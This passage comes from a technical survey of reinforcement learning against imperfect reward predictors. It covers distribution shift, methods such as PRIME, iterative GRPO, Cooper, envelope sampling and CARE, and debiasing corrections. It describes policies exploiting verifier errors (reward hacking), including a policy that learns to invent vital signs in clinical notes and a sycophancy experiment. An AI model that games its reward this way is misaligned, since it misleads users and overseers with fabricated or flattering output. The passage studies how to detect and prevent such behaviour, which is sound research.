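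Longer training gives the policy more chances to exploit predictor errors. Had Wang and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, they would have seen only three of the six exploited biases and judged the other three harmless. Steps are a poor unit for comparing studies because the number of rollouts per step varies. Egashira and colleagues scored 256 rollouts per step, so their near-miss error had become dominant after about 13,000 rollouts. Huang and colleagues scored 8,192 per step, and their fine-tuned verifier went unexploited for about 3.7 million rollouts. The xVerify run lasted only a fifth longer than that.

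## How predictors go stale, and which new rollouts to label

A reward predictor can lose accuracy during training even if the policy never finds an exploit, because it learned from rollouts of earlier policies but has to score rollouts of the current one. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

Suppose a predictor accepts 2% of wrong rollouts with an arithmetic slip and 50% of those with a subtle gap in the argument. If 90% of wrong rollouts contain a slip at the start of training and the rest contain a gap, the false-positive rate is about 7%. After the policy gets better at arithmetic, slips might make up only 20% of its wrong rollouts. The false-positive rate would then be about 40%, even though the predictor still accepts the same share of each kind of mistake.

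### Mistakes that become harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B judged maths solutions without a reference answer. This is the verifier mentioned earlier, which rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Youden's index $J$ can't exceed the share of wrong solutions that a verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems on which every tested model had given at least one wrong solution.

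The weaker models often contradicted themselves, while the stronger ones made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and stayed consistent with it to the end. Using a better verifier didn't help much. GPT-4o's advantage over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger, because both verifiers missed more mistakes.

A policy that starts to solve harder problems also gets more false rejections, partly because the verifiers tended to compare its answer with one they had worked out themselves. On hard problems, the verifier's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections.

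These measurements compare finished models, so they don't measure how fast a predictor loses accuracy within one GRPO run. A policy may change less in a single run than Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B. But none of these models was trained against the verifiers, so the figures leave out exploitation, which would make the decline worse.

### A fixed and an updated predictor in the same training

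Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured the decline during training. Their method, PRIME, trains a process model alongside the policy and gives a reward to every token. The process model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for token $t$ of rollout $o$ compares it with a fixed reference model:

$$v_t = c\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

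The constant $c$ is 0.05, so a token gets a reward of 0.035 if the process model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. A rollout's score is the sum of its token rewards. A sigmoid turns this score into a probability of success, and a cross-entropy loss fits that probability to the rollout's true outcome. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had shown that a model trained this way learns rewards for individual steps from outcome labels alone.

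One training step of PRIME works as follows:

1. The policy writes four rollouts for each of 256 prompts, and a rule or a set of tests checks each one.
2. The program drops prompts that are too easy or too hard.
3. The process model scores every token, then learns from the same rollouts and their true outcomes.
4. The policy update uses an advantage that adds the token rewards to the true outcome reward.

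Cui and colleagues tested whether the updates matter by training a process model on 500,000 examples from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, then freezing it in one run and continuing to update it in another. The frozen model started out accurate but became steadily worse at distinguishing the policy's correct rollouts from its wrong ones. The updated model became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better.

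A process model with no prior training as a reward model did even better. It began as a copy of the policy's starting weights, so its first rewards were all zero, and it learned only from the policy's own rollouts. Cui and colleagues suspect this largely avoids the shift. If so, half a million examples from other models were less useful than fresh labels on the policy's own output.

Slightly delayed updates to the process model can be good enough. When the model learned from a batch before scoring it, its accuracy rose, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

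These runs always included the true outcome reward, so they don't show what a stale predictor does when it is the only reward. The benefit also depended on the algorithm. After 240 steps, PRIME raised the average over seven benchmarks from 36.1% to 37.8% with GRPO, and from 36.9% to 41.0% with RLOO, the variant that compares each rollout with the average of the others.

### Retraining in rounds or at every step

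*DeepSeekMath* used a simpler remedy called iterative GRPO. After a round of training, it sampled new rollouts from the policy, labelled them by checking the answers, and continued training the reward model on them, mixing in 10% of the older data so that the reward model would not forget it. The next round used the updated reward model, with the current policy as the new reference model. Two rounds improved the policy, the first more than the second.

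Replacing the reference model weakens the KL penalty, because the policy may move away from a new starting point in each round. If every round runs to its optimum, the exponential weights from the previous section multiply:

$$\pi_{\text{after two rounds}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\hat r_1/\beta}\; e^{\hat r_2/\beta}$$

Here $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the predicted rewards in the two rounds. An error that survives retraining counts twice. In the previous section's example with $\beta = 0.2$, the worthless output's share rises from 13% after one round to 96% after two. Retraining therefore has to remove the error, which it can do only if the new labels include examples of it.

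*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model scores each rollout using the question and a reference answer. GRPO updates the policy with these scores, and then the reward model trains on one pair of responses per question. The better response is a rollout that a rule-based checker accepts. For the worse one, another language model rewrites that rollout to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong.

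The design suits the checker because its acceptances are reliable labels, even though it would reject too many correct answers if used as the reward. On VerifyBench, 96% of the answers that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Hong and colleagues report that the updates reduced reward hacking and that average accuracy rose by 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

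However, Cooper's wrong examples come from a rewriting model, not from the policy. If the policy learns to submit an empty answer that the reward model accepts, that answer never becomes a negative example in the training pairs. PRIME avoids this gap because its process model learns from the policy's own failures. Cooper also skips a question when the checker accepts none of the rollouts for it, so the reward model gets no update on the questions where false positives are most likely to dominate.

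The methods differ in how many true labels they need and in what happens without them:

| Method | True labels | If the labels stop |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative GRPO | A new set of labelled rollouts in each round | The last predictor stays in use and goes stale |
| PRIME | One per rollout, or about 600,000 in the full run of 592 steps | The process model goes stale, and the policy loses its outcome reward too |
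| Cooper | One reference answer per question | The reward model can't learn from new questions or score them as designed |
| Policy as its own judge, as in *DeepSeek-V4* | Few human labels | The judge keeps changing with the policy, without an outside correction |

A reward that changes with the policy can become less accurate. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO using a majority vote as the reward, counting a rollout as correct if it gave the group's most common answer. The policies improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Before the collapse, the majority answers were right less and less often, and the updates kept reinforcing them. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the prompts whose majority answer was wrong. A policy that grades itself could also reinforce its own wrong answers, although this experiment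 used a majority vote rather than a trained judge.

### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

A developer who has a rule or a set of tests can label every rollout. If each label takes an expert's time, the developer has to choose a few to label. At the start of training, the obvious choice, a random sample from the current policy, contains few, if any, of the outputs that the predictor overrates. If these make up one in a thousand outputs, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, even though training may later make them the most common output.

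Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling, a different way to choose the distribution $\rho$ from which to draw outputs for labelling. They assume that an expert labels $n$ outputs, the developer corrects the predictor with those labels, and only then does the policy train against the corrected predictor.

#### The bound

Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the corrected prediction. The regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one, counting both the true reward and the KL penalty. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty,

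$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\; \operatorname{Var}_\rho(r-\hat r)$$

The variance measures the prediction error that remains on outputs drawn from $\rho$. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability under $\rho$, across the policies that are optimal for $\hat r$, $r$ or any mixture of the two. The proof follows the path from the optimal policy for $\hat r$ to the optimal policy for $r$. At each point on this path, the variance of the error is at most $C$ times its variance under $\rho$.

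In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the probability of a worthless output from 0.001 to 0.96. If the labelled rollouts come from the base policy, the error variance is only 0.001, so the predictor looks excellent. But the coverage factor is about 960, which cancels the benefit of the error being rare.

#### The sampling rule

The developer can't calculate $C$ without knowing the true reward, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected prediction both lie within a certain distance of the original predictor. Each reward within that distance has its own optimal policy. For each output, the researchers take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. The resulting distribution, called the envelope, has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor.

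To sample from it, the developer first trains a trial policy against the uncorrected predictor. The program then draws outputs from that policy and keeps each one with a probability proportional to

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\sigma(p)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(p) = \min\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\; S\right)$$

Here $p$ is the output's probability under the trial policy. $M$ and $S$ set the assumed distance; $M$ limits the typical size of a correction, and $S$ limits its range. The weight $w$ is larger for rarer outputs. With $\sigma/\beta = 3$, an output with probability 0.001 is ten times as likely to survive as one with probability 0.5. The labels therefore go to outputs that training against the predictor would favour, with extra weight on rare ones.

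#### How many labels it takes

A theorem compares how many labels different sampling methods need in a simplified case, where the predictor overrates $K$ bad outputs and each label corrects only the output that received it. These outputs have a total probability of $\varepsilon$ under the base policy. Finding all $K$ is like the coupon collector's problem, because random samples increasingly repeat outputs already found. Any sampling method needs on the order of $K\log K$ labels, and the envelope achieves this if the optimisation is strong enough. Sampling from the base policy takes about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many.

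With 100 overrated outputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, labelling about 1,540 samples from the envelope covers all 100 with a probability of at least 95%. Labelling 7,100 samples from the base policy leaves at least 12 of them unlabelled, also with a probability of at least 95%. A real predictor generalises from one output to similar ones, so it should need fewer labels in both cases.

#### Clinical notes

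In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The predictor, Qwen3-8B, scored each note against a list of nine elements that a complete note should contain, including vital signs. It gave credit for invented vital signs. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the predictor gave 18 out of 18 to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72.

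GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward in place of physicians. For each sampling method, another model rewrote the predictor's criteria after seeing eight labelled notes. The policy then trained by direct preference optimisation, with three seeds. A note counts as severe fabrication if it contains at least three invented vital signs.

| Updates | Severe fabrication, base-policy labels | Severe fabrication, envelope labels | Quality, base-policy labels | Quality, envelope labels |
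|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

No difference was visible after 32 updates, but by 128 updates the quality gap was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope labels prevented the damage, but the resulting model was hardly better than the untrained one. The 19.8% figure depends heavily on one seed, which produced 26 of the 38 severe cases, though fabrication also rose with the other two seeds.

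The criteria rewritten from base-policy labels and those rewritten from envelope labels differ less than the theory suggests. For the one seed whose criteria the paper prints in full, both versions penalised invented vital signs. The base-policy version was too lenient, generally just reducing the score, while the envelope version gave zero for any made-up set of numbers.

An earlier version of the experiment used older models and a single seed. After training, 22.1% of notes contained severe fabrication with the uncorrected predictor, 17.4% with base-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

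#### Sycophancy

The other experiment used 58 trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the predictor rewarded agreement with the user. With only two outputs per question, the researchers could calculate the optimal policy directly instead of training one.

The base policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected predictor raised this to 37.7%. After labelling 256 samples from the base policy, the error was still 33.5%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers. With 256 labelled samples from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base policy.

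#### Whether the reweighting is needed

A simpler method is to label random outputs of the trial policy and skip the weights. In the clinical experiment, after 64 updates, this left 1 severe case in 192 notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the base policy. The two methods had 17 of their 24 labelled notes in common. On the trivia questions, the simpler method reduced the error to 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the envelope.

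The weights mattered in a simulation where the predictor overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The trial policy concentrated on the most overrated output, so labelling its rollouts corrected that error but left most of the regret. With 64 envelope labels, almost all of the regret disappeared. Repeated rounds of training and labelling might find the four outputs one at a time, but each would need its own training run.

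The weights also help if the predictor underrates good outputs. The envelope gives these outputs more weight, whereas a trial policy moves away from them, so its samples don't reveal the error.

#### The assumption behind it

The guarantee requires the true reward to be close to the predictor, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify this. They suggest setting $M$ to about the typical difference between the two rewards on the trial policy's outputs, but estimating that difference already takes some true labels. If the true reward is farther from the predictor than $M$ allows, the envelope may put very little weight on the outputs that would reveal the error.

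Sampling can also take a lot of compute. In the sycophancy experiment, the program would have drawn between 10 and 13 billion outputs for each one it kept, depending on the settings. The researchers avoided this by calculating the envelope exactly, which is impossible for long texts. For the clinical notes, they chose $S$ so that about 80% of the draws were kept, which keeps the envelope close to the trial policy. They also describe a way to train a model to sample from the envelope, but have tested it only on small sets of outputs.

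None of the experiments used GRPO. The theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, while a GRPO run usually stops earlier and finds only the exploits it samples. The true reward for the clinical notes also came from a language model, so any error it shares with the predictor would go unnoticed.

### Choosing prompts instead of rollouts

Active labelling spends the budget on selected prompts during training. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a label is the correct answer to a prompt, which is enough to score all of its rollouts. The remaining prompts use the majority vote. To decide which prompts deserve a label, they compare the advantages $A$ that the true rewards would give with the advantages $\hat A$ from the vote:

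$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \hat A_i)^2}$$

Suppose that five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, two are correct and one is wrong in another way. The majority vote rewards the five, and the gap is 5.3. If none of the eight had been correct, the true advantages would all be zero and the gap would be 2.8. A label is therefore more useful on a prompt where the policy sometimes succeeds but most rollouts agree on a wrong answer than on one it never solves. Wang and colleagues also prove that a larger gap lowers the upper limit on how well the two gradients can align.

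Calculating the gap requires the label, so the CARE method predicts the gap instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the rollouts' hidden states, lengths and spread of answers. Another estimates how many of the outvoted rollouts are correct. CARE keeps the majority vote where it seems reliable, requests labels where the vote is doubtful and the expected gap is large, and drops the other prompts. Each new label also helps to train the classifiers.

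The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks with labels for 20% of the prompts.

| Rewards | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for all prompts | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Labels for random prompts, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
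| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |

Labelling a random 20% of prompts gave almost no benefit, because wrong votes on the other 80% still ruined training. CARE beat even the method that knew the true gaps, but that method kept the votes on all its unlabelled prompts. The other methods also improved when they trained only on their labelled prompts. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from dropping prompts, and a developer with a doubtful predictor could try that before buying more labels.

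In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose prompts before training starts. Their system ranks unlabelled questions by the model's uncertainty and labels a small sample spread across the ranking. The results from this sample determine which questions to exclude, which to send for labelling and which to train on without a label. Yang and colleagues report higher scores on standard benchmarks with 10% of the labels than with full supervision.

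Neither system has been shown to work with a trained reward predictor. The gap would be easy to adapt by calculating $\hat A$ from the predicted rewards, but CARE's classifiers would need to change because they rely on counting votes.

Active labelling and envelope sampling suit different kinds of label. A correct answer can be used to score every rollout of a prompt, including later ones, so the choice of prompt matters most, whereas a physician's verdict on a clinical note applies only to that note, so the choice of rollout matters too. CARE considers only rollouts that the policy already produces, so it can respond to a new error only after the error appears. Envelope sampling looks for errors in advance, but the developer has to train a trial policy and guess how far the predictor is from the true reward.

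## Correcting the update with a few true labels

A developer can also use true labels to correct the policy update without retraining the predictor. One way is to measure the predictor's error rates before training and adjust every reward for them. Another is to label a random part of each batch during training and use the errors found there to correct the update. Measuring the rates once takes fewer labels, but it assumes that errors depend only on whether a rollout is correct.

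### Debiasing the reward

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, assemble equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to them, and count how many of each the predictor misjudges. With $f$ as the false-positive rate, each predicted reward $\hat r_i$ of 0 or 1 becomes

$$c_i = \frac{\hat r_i - f}{J}$$

Natarajan and colleagues devised this correction in 2013 for classifiers trained on noisy labels. The example predictor from earlier sections has a false-positive rate of 0.1, a false-negative rate of 0.2 and a $J$ of 0.7, so the corrected reward is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted rollout and −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. The predictor accepts 80% of correct rollouts, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. For wrong rollouts the average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, so the corrected rewards equal the true ones on average.

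In standard GRPO this changes nothing. The correction subtracts the same $f$ from every reward in a group and divides by the same $J$, and standard GRPO's normalisation cancels any such shift and rescaling, as it does for a predictor's scores. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation in the denominator. They estimate the variance that the true rewards would have had, by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that random errors add:

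$$Z = \operatorname{Var}(c) - \frac{\bar c\,m(1-m) + (1-\bar c)\,f(1-f)}{J^2}$$

Here $m$ is the false-negative rate, $\bar c$ is the group's mean corrected reward, and the variance uses a divisor of $G-1$. The advantage is $(c_i-\bar c)/\sqrt{Z}$. If the example predictor accepts three of eight rollouts, $\operatorname{Var}(c)$ is 0.55 and errors account for 0.24 of it, so $Z$ is 0.31. The accepted rollouts get an advantage of 1.61 instead of 1.29, and the rejected ones get −0.97 instead of −0.77. Dr. GRPO needs no denominator, and its expected gradient equals the one from true rewards.

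$Z$ can be negative when groups are small. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepts only 61% of correct solutions, so if it accepts four of five rollouts, the formula gives an estimated success rate of 133% and a $Z$ of −0.32. The algorithm then replaces $Z$ with an unspecified small positive constant. With a constant of 0.01, the one rejected rollout would get an advantage of −13.6, compared with −2 in standard GRPO. On a prompt that the policy solves 75% of the time, about one in eight groups of five would have four accepted rollouts. In practice, a cap on the size of the gradient limits the effect of such large advantages.

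### Results with artificial and real errors

The main experiments trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for ten passes through the data. They used five rollouts per prompt, a KL weight of 0.01, no ratio clipping and one random seed. The first table shows accuracy after Dr. GRPO training on verdicts that the program flipped at known rates. With no verdicts flipped, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

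| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

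The correction helped in every row, but at a $J$ of 0.3 or 0.1 both models still ended 6 to 27 points below their results with clean rewards. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies random variation along with the signal. On the harder MATH set, with rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the correction raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% it reached with clean rewards.

For the tests with real predictors, El Mansouri and colleagues turned the scores of three public reward models into verdicts by accepting every rollout with a positive score. They based the correction on the error rates listed earlier for these models.

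| Task and algorithm | Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| GSM8K, GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 79.12% |
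| GSM8K, GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 75.18% |
| APPS (code), Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| APPS (code), Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.55% | 8.68% |

All eight differences are positive, but most are small for single runs. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran standard GRPO with debiased rewards and the ordinary standard deviation, which in theory should match the uncorrected version. The two versions differed by 0.3 points with artificial errors, 0.8 with AceMath and 3.7 with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. Since the theory predicts no difference, the 3.7-point drop is better read as variation between runs, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as confirmation that debiasing needs the variance adjustment. Of the eight differences, only the two math gains for Llama-3.2-1B, 4.5 and 6.7 points, are larger than 3.7 points.

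Some of the corrected Llama runs with artificial errors also beat the clean run, by up to 5.3 points. The paper suggests that the correction acts as a regulariser. But the correction is designed to reproduce the clean gradient on average, and doing so would not explain why these runs beat the clean one.

### What dividing by J amounts to

Under Dr. GRPO, the group mean removes $f$ from the corrected reward and leaves

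$$c_i-\operatorname{mean}(c) = \frac{\hat r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\hat r)}{J}$$

With one global pair of error rates, the correction therefore multiplies every advantage in the run by the same number, $1/J$, so it can't change which rollouts the update favours. The KL penalty isn't multiplied, so the full objective is $1/J$ times an uncorrected objective with a KL weight of $J\beta$. For AceMath, this lowers the effective KL weight from 0.01 to 0.0059. Fontana and colleagues showed that AdamW largely cancels a factor that multiplies the whole objective, so the main lasting change should be the weaker KL penalty. Gradient clipping also matters, because larger gradients reach the cap more often.

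A developer could get almost the same run without any labels by lowering the KL weight and the cap. The labels only indicate how far to lower them. El Mansouri and colleagues report no such control, and their only ablation varies the ratio clipping that the main runs omit. It trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps:

| Error rates | Neither | Correction only | PPO clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
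| 0.1 and 0.2 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 41.8% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

Ordinary clipping helped about as much as the correction. Using both worked best, so clipping doesn't explain the correction's benefit. With much tighter clipping, the correction added 1.1 and 0.8 points at the two lower noise levels but lost 1.2 at the highest. This would fit if the correction changes how far each batch moves the policy, although AdamW should cancel most of that effect. A weaker KL penalty is also an unconvincing explanation, because a penalty this small can have little effect in 50 steps. The gain is too consistent to dismiss as chance, but its cause is unclear. A run with matched settings would take little compute and could identify the cause.

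With standard GRPO, the correction also changes how much weight each group gets, because the ratio between $\sqrt{Z}$ and the ordinary standard deviation differs from group to group. Within a group, it still multiplies every advantage by the same positive number.

#### Where the rates come from

The calibration set contains no rollouts from the policy. Its wrong solutions are the altered ones described earlier, and its correct ones come from the dataset, so neither error rate measures how often the predictor errs on the rollouts it scores in training. Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 747 solutions of each kind, the paper's bound on the relative error in $J$ is 18% to 24% at 95% confidence, and the usual standard-error formula gives an estimate of 6% to 10%.

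The training results cast doubt on the estimated rates. The estimated $J$ is 0.59 for AceMath and 0.46 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM, so uncorrected training should work better with AceMath, but it worked worse in all three comparisons, by 1.7, 4.1 and 11.5 points. Either the rates are different on the policy's own rollouts, or the errors follow patterns that a pair of rates can't describe.

Under Dr. GRPO, a wrong estimate only means dividing every update by the wrong constant. This makes the method hard to break, but it also limits what the method can repair. The earlier predictor, which is perfect on 80% of prompts but misleading on the rest, has an average $J$ of 0.64, so the correction makes every update 1.56 times as large, including the harmful ones. Where the predictor favours confident summaries, the correction strengthens the push towards them by the same factor as the push towards correct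 answers. El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates that depend on the prompt to future work.

The calibration labels are still useful for estimating $J$ early, which Rad and colleagues advise because more training can't help if $J$ is zero or negative. Dividing by $J$ can't correct for the extra harm that false positives did in their runs.

### Backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction reconstructs an unbiased reward from both error rates, as El Mansouri and colleagues do. The forward correction leaves the reward alone and reweights the terms of the gradient, using only the false-negative rate $m$. Weights with the required property are

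$$w_{\text{accepted}} = m, \qquad w_{\text{rejected}} = m-1$$

For the example predictor, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct rollout has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is $-J$. The average update therefore pushes down wrong rollouts and gives correct ones zero weight. Because probabilities must sum to one, this update has the same direction as rewarding correct rollouts, at $J$ times the size. The false-positive rate affects only the size. The forward weights aren't divided by $J$, so they don't become very large when $J$ is small.

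The two weights differ by exactly 1, so each equals the predicted reward minus a constant. Subtracting the group mean would cancel that constant and undo the weighting. According to Gupta and Joshi, this is why both corrections come after the group normalisation.

A correction that needs only the false-negative rate suits rule-based checkers, because their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker. A language model used as a verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, which gives a $J$ of 0.50. They estimate the rule's false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small verifier. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and the verifier checks 60 of the 600 rejections and finds 10 correct. Scaling up to all 600 gives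 an estimated 100 wrongly rejected rollouts. If the 400 acceptances are right, the false-negative rate is 100 / 500 = 20%.

When false negatives depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected errors could also harm abilities outside the training task. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

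A developer may not need to estimate an error rate if a verifier can recheck the rule's rejections. TinyV, another system in Gupta and Joshi's review, sends those rejections to a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and uses its verdicts as rewards. This gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step, though TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported.

#### Why the forward correction failed on the model's own mistakes

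Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on their maths problems with 50% of the answer keys wrong. They supplied the true noise rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate, but the correction gave no consistent improvement over plain GRPO. On the database problems with human labelling errors, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected labels, compared with 5.7 to 12.1% for plain GRPO.

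The failure follows from the weights. If mislabelled problems are about as hard as the others, half of all correct rollouts are graded against a wrong key, so $m$ is about 0.5 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.5 on every problem. These weights favour correct answers where the key is right, but they favour a mistake where the key is one of the model's common mistakes. A correction would have to reverse the sign on the mislabelled problems, and an average rate does not identify them. The same problem arises with a learned predictor that makes the same mistakes as the policy.

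### Labelling part of every batch

A developer can correct the update without a noise model by scoring all rollouts with the predictor, obtaining true rewards for a small random sample, and adjusting for the differences between predicted and true rewards. Statisticians call this a difference estimator and use it in survey sampling.

Let a batch contain $N$ rollouts, and write $g_i$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ of rollout $i$. Draw a random subset $S$ of $n$ rollouts and find their true rewards. The estimate of the policy gradient is

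$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_i\,g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(r_i-\hat r_i)\,g_i$$

Every rollout is equally likely to enter $S$, so the second term averages to the same expression over the whole batch:

$$E_S[U] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_i\,g_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\hat r_i)\,g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,g_i$$

The predictions cancel, leaving the true policy gradient. This holds for any predictor, including one that favours long answers or that the policy has learned to exploit. Each difference between the true and predicted reward must be applied to the rollout it came from, because subtracting the group mean would remove an average difference added to every reward.

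The same estimate can be written as a corrected reward. An unlabelled rollout keeps $\hat r_i$, and a labelled one gets

$$c_i = \hat r_i + \frac{N}{n}\,(r_i-\hat r_i)$$

When one rollout in ten is labelled, each labelled false positive gets a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. On average, nine unlabelled false positives keep a reward of 1 for each labelled one, so the rewards sum to zero. If a type of false positive becomes more common in the policy's outputs, it is also labelled more often, whereas error rates measured before training stay fixed.

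#### How many labels it takes

The variance of each component of $U$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(U) = \frac{V_r}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{V_e}{n}$$

where $V_r$ is the variance of $r_i g_i$ across rollouts and $V_e$ is that of $(r_i-\hat r_i)g_i$. The first part comes from sampling the rollouts and would remain even if every rollout had a label. The second part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labels, and it is small when the predictor is accurate.

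A developer could instead train on the labelled rollouts alone, which would replace $V_e$ with $V_r$. The predictor therefore helps only if its errors vary less than the true rewards. Its errors may vary more on hard and easy prompts, where nearly all true rewards are equal. Multiplying all predictions by a fixed weight $\kappa$ solves this problem and keeps the estimate unbiased. The best $\kappa$ reduces the variance from labelling to $1-\alpha^2$ of its value without a predictor, where $\alpha$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards.

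The table gives the variance from labelling for the example predictor, relative to training on the labelled rollouts alone. The values hold if average rewards have been subtracted and the size of a rollout's gradient is unrelated to its reward.

| Success rate | Predictions at full weight | Predictions at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 0.87 |

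A predictor with a $J$ of 0.7 therefore saves about half the labels at best, and much less on hard or easy prompts.

Removing the bias also usually takes more rollouts than tolerating harmless errors. At a 50% success rate with 10% of rollouts labelled, the corrected update needs about 5.5 times as many rollouts as one using only true rewards to be equally precise. The uncorrected predictor needs only about twice as many if its errors are random. The two methods need the same number when about a third of the rollouts have labels. With 1% labelled, the correction needs 51 times as many rollouts as true rewards would, and labelling even that share of a run the size of *DeepSeek-R1*'s would take 53,000 expert verdicts. The correction makes sense when the developer expects errors that training will amplify, but it would usually slow learning further when the errors only slow learning.

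#### What normalisation does to it

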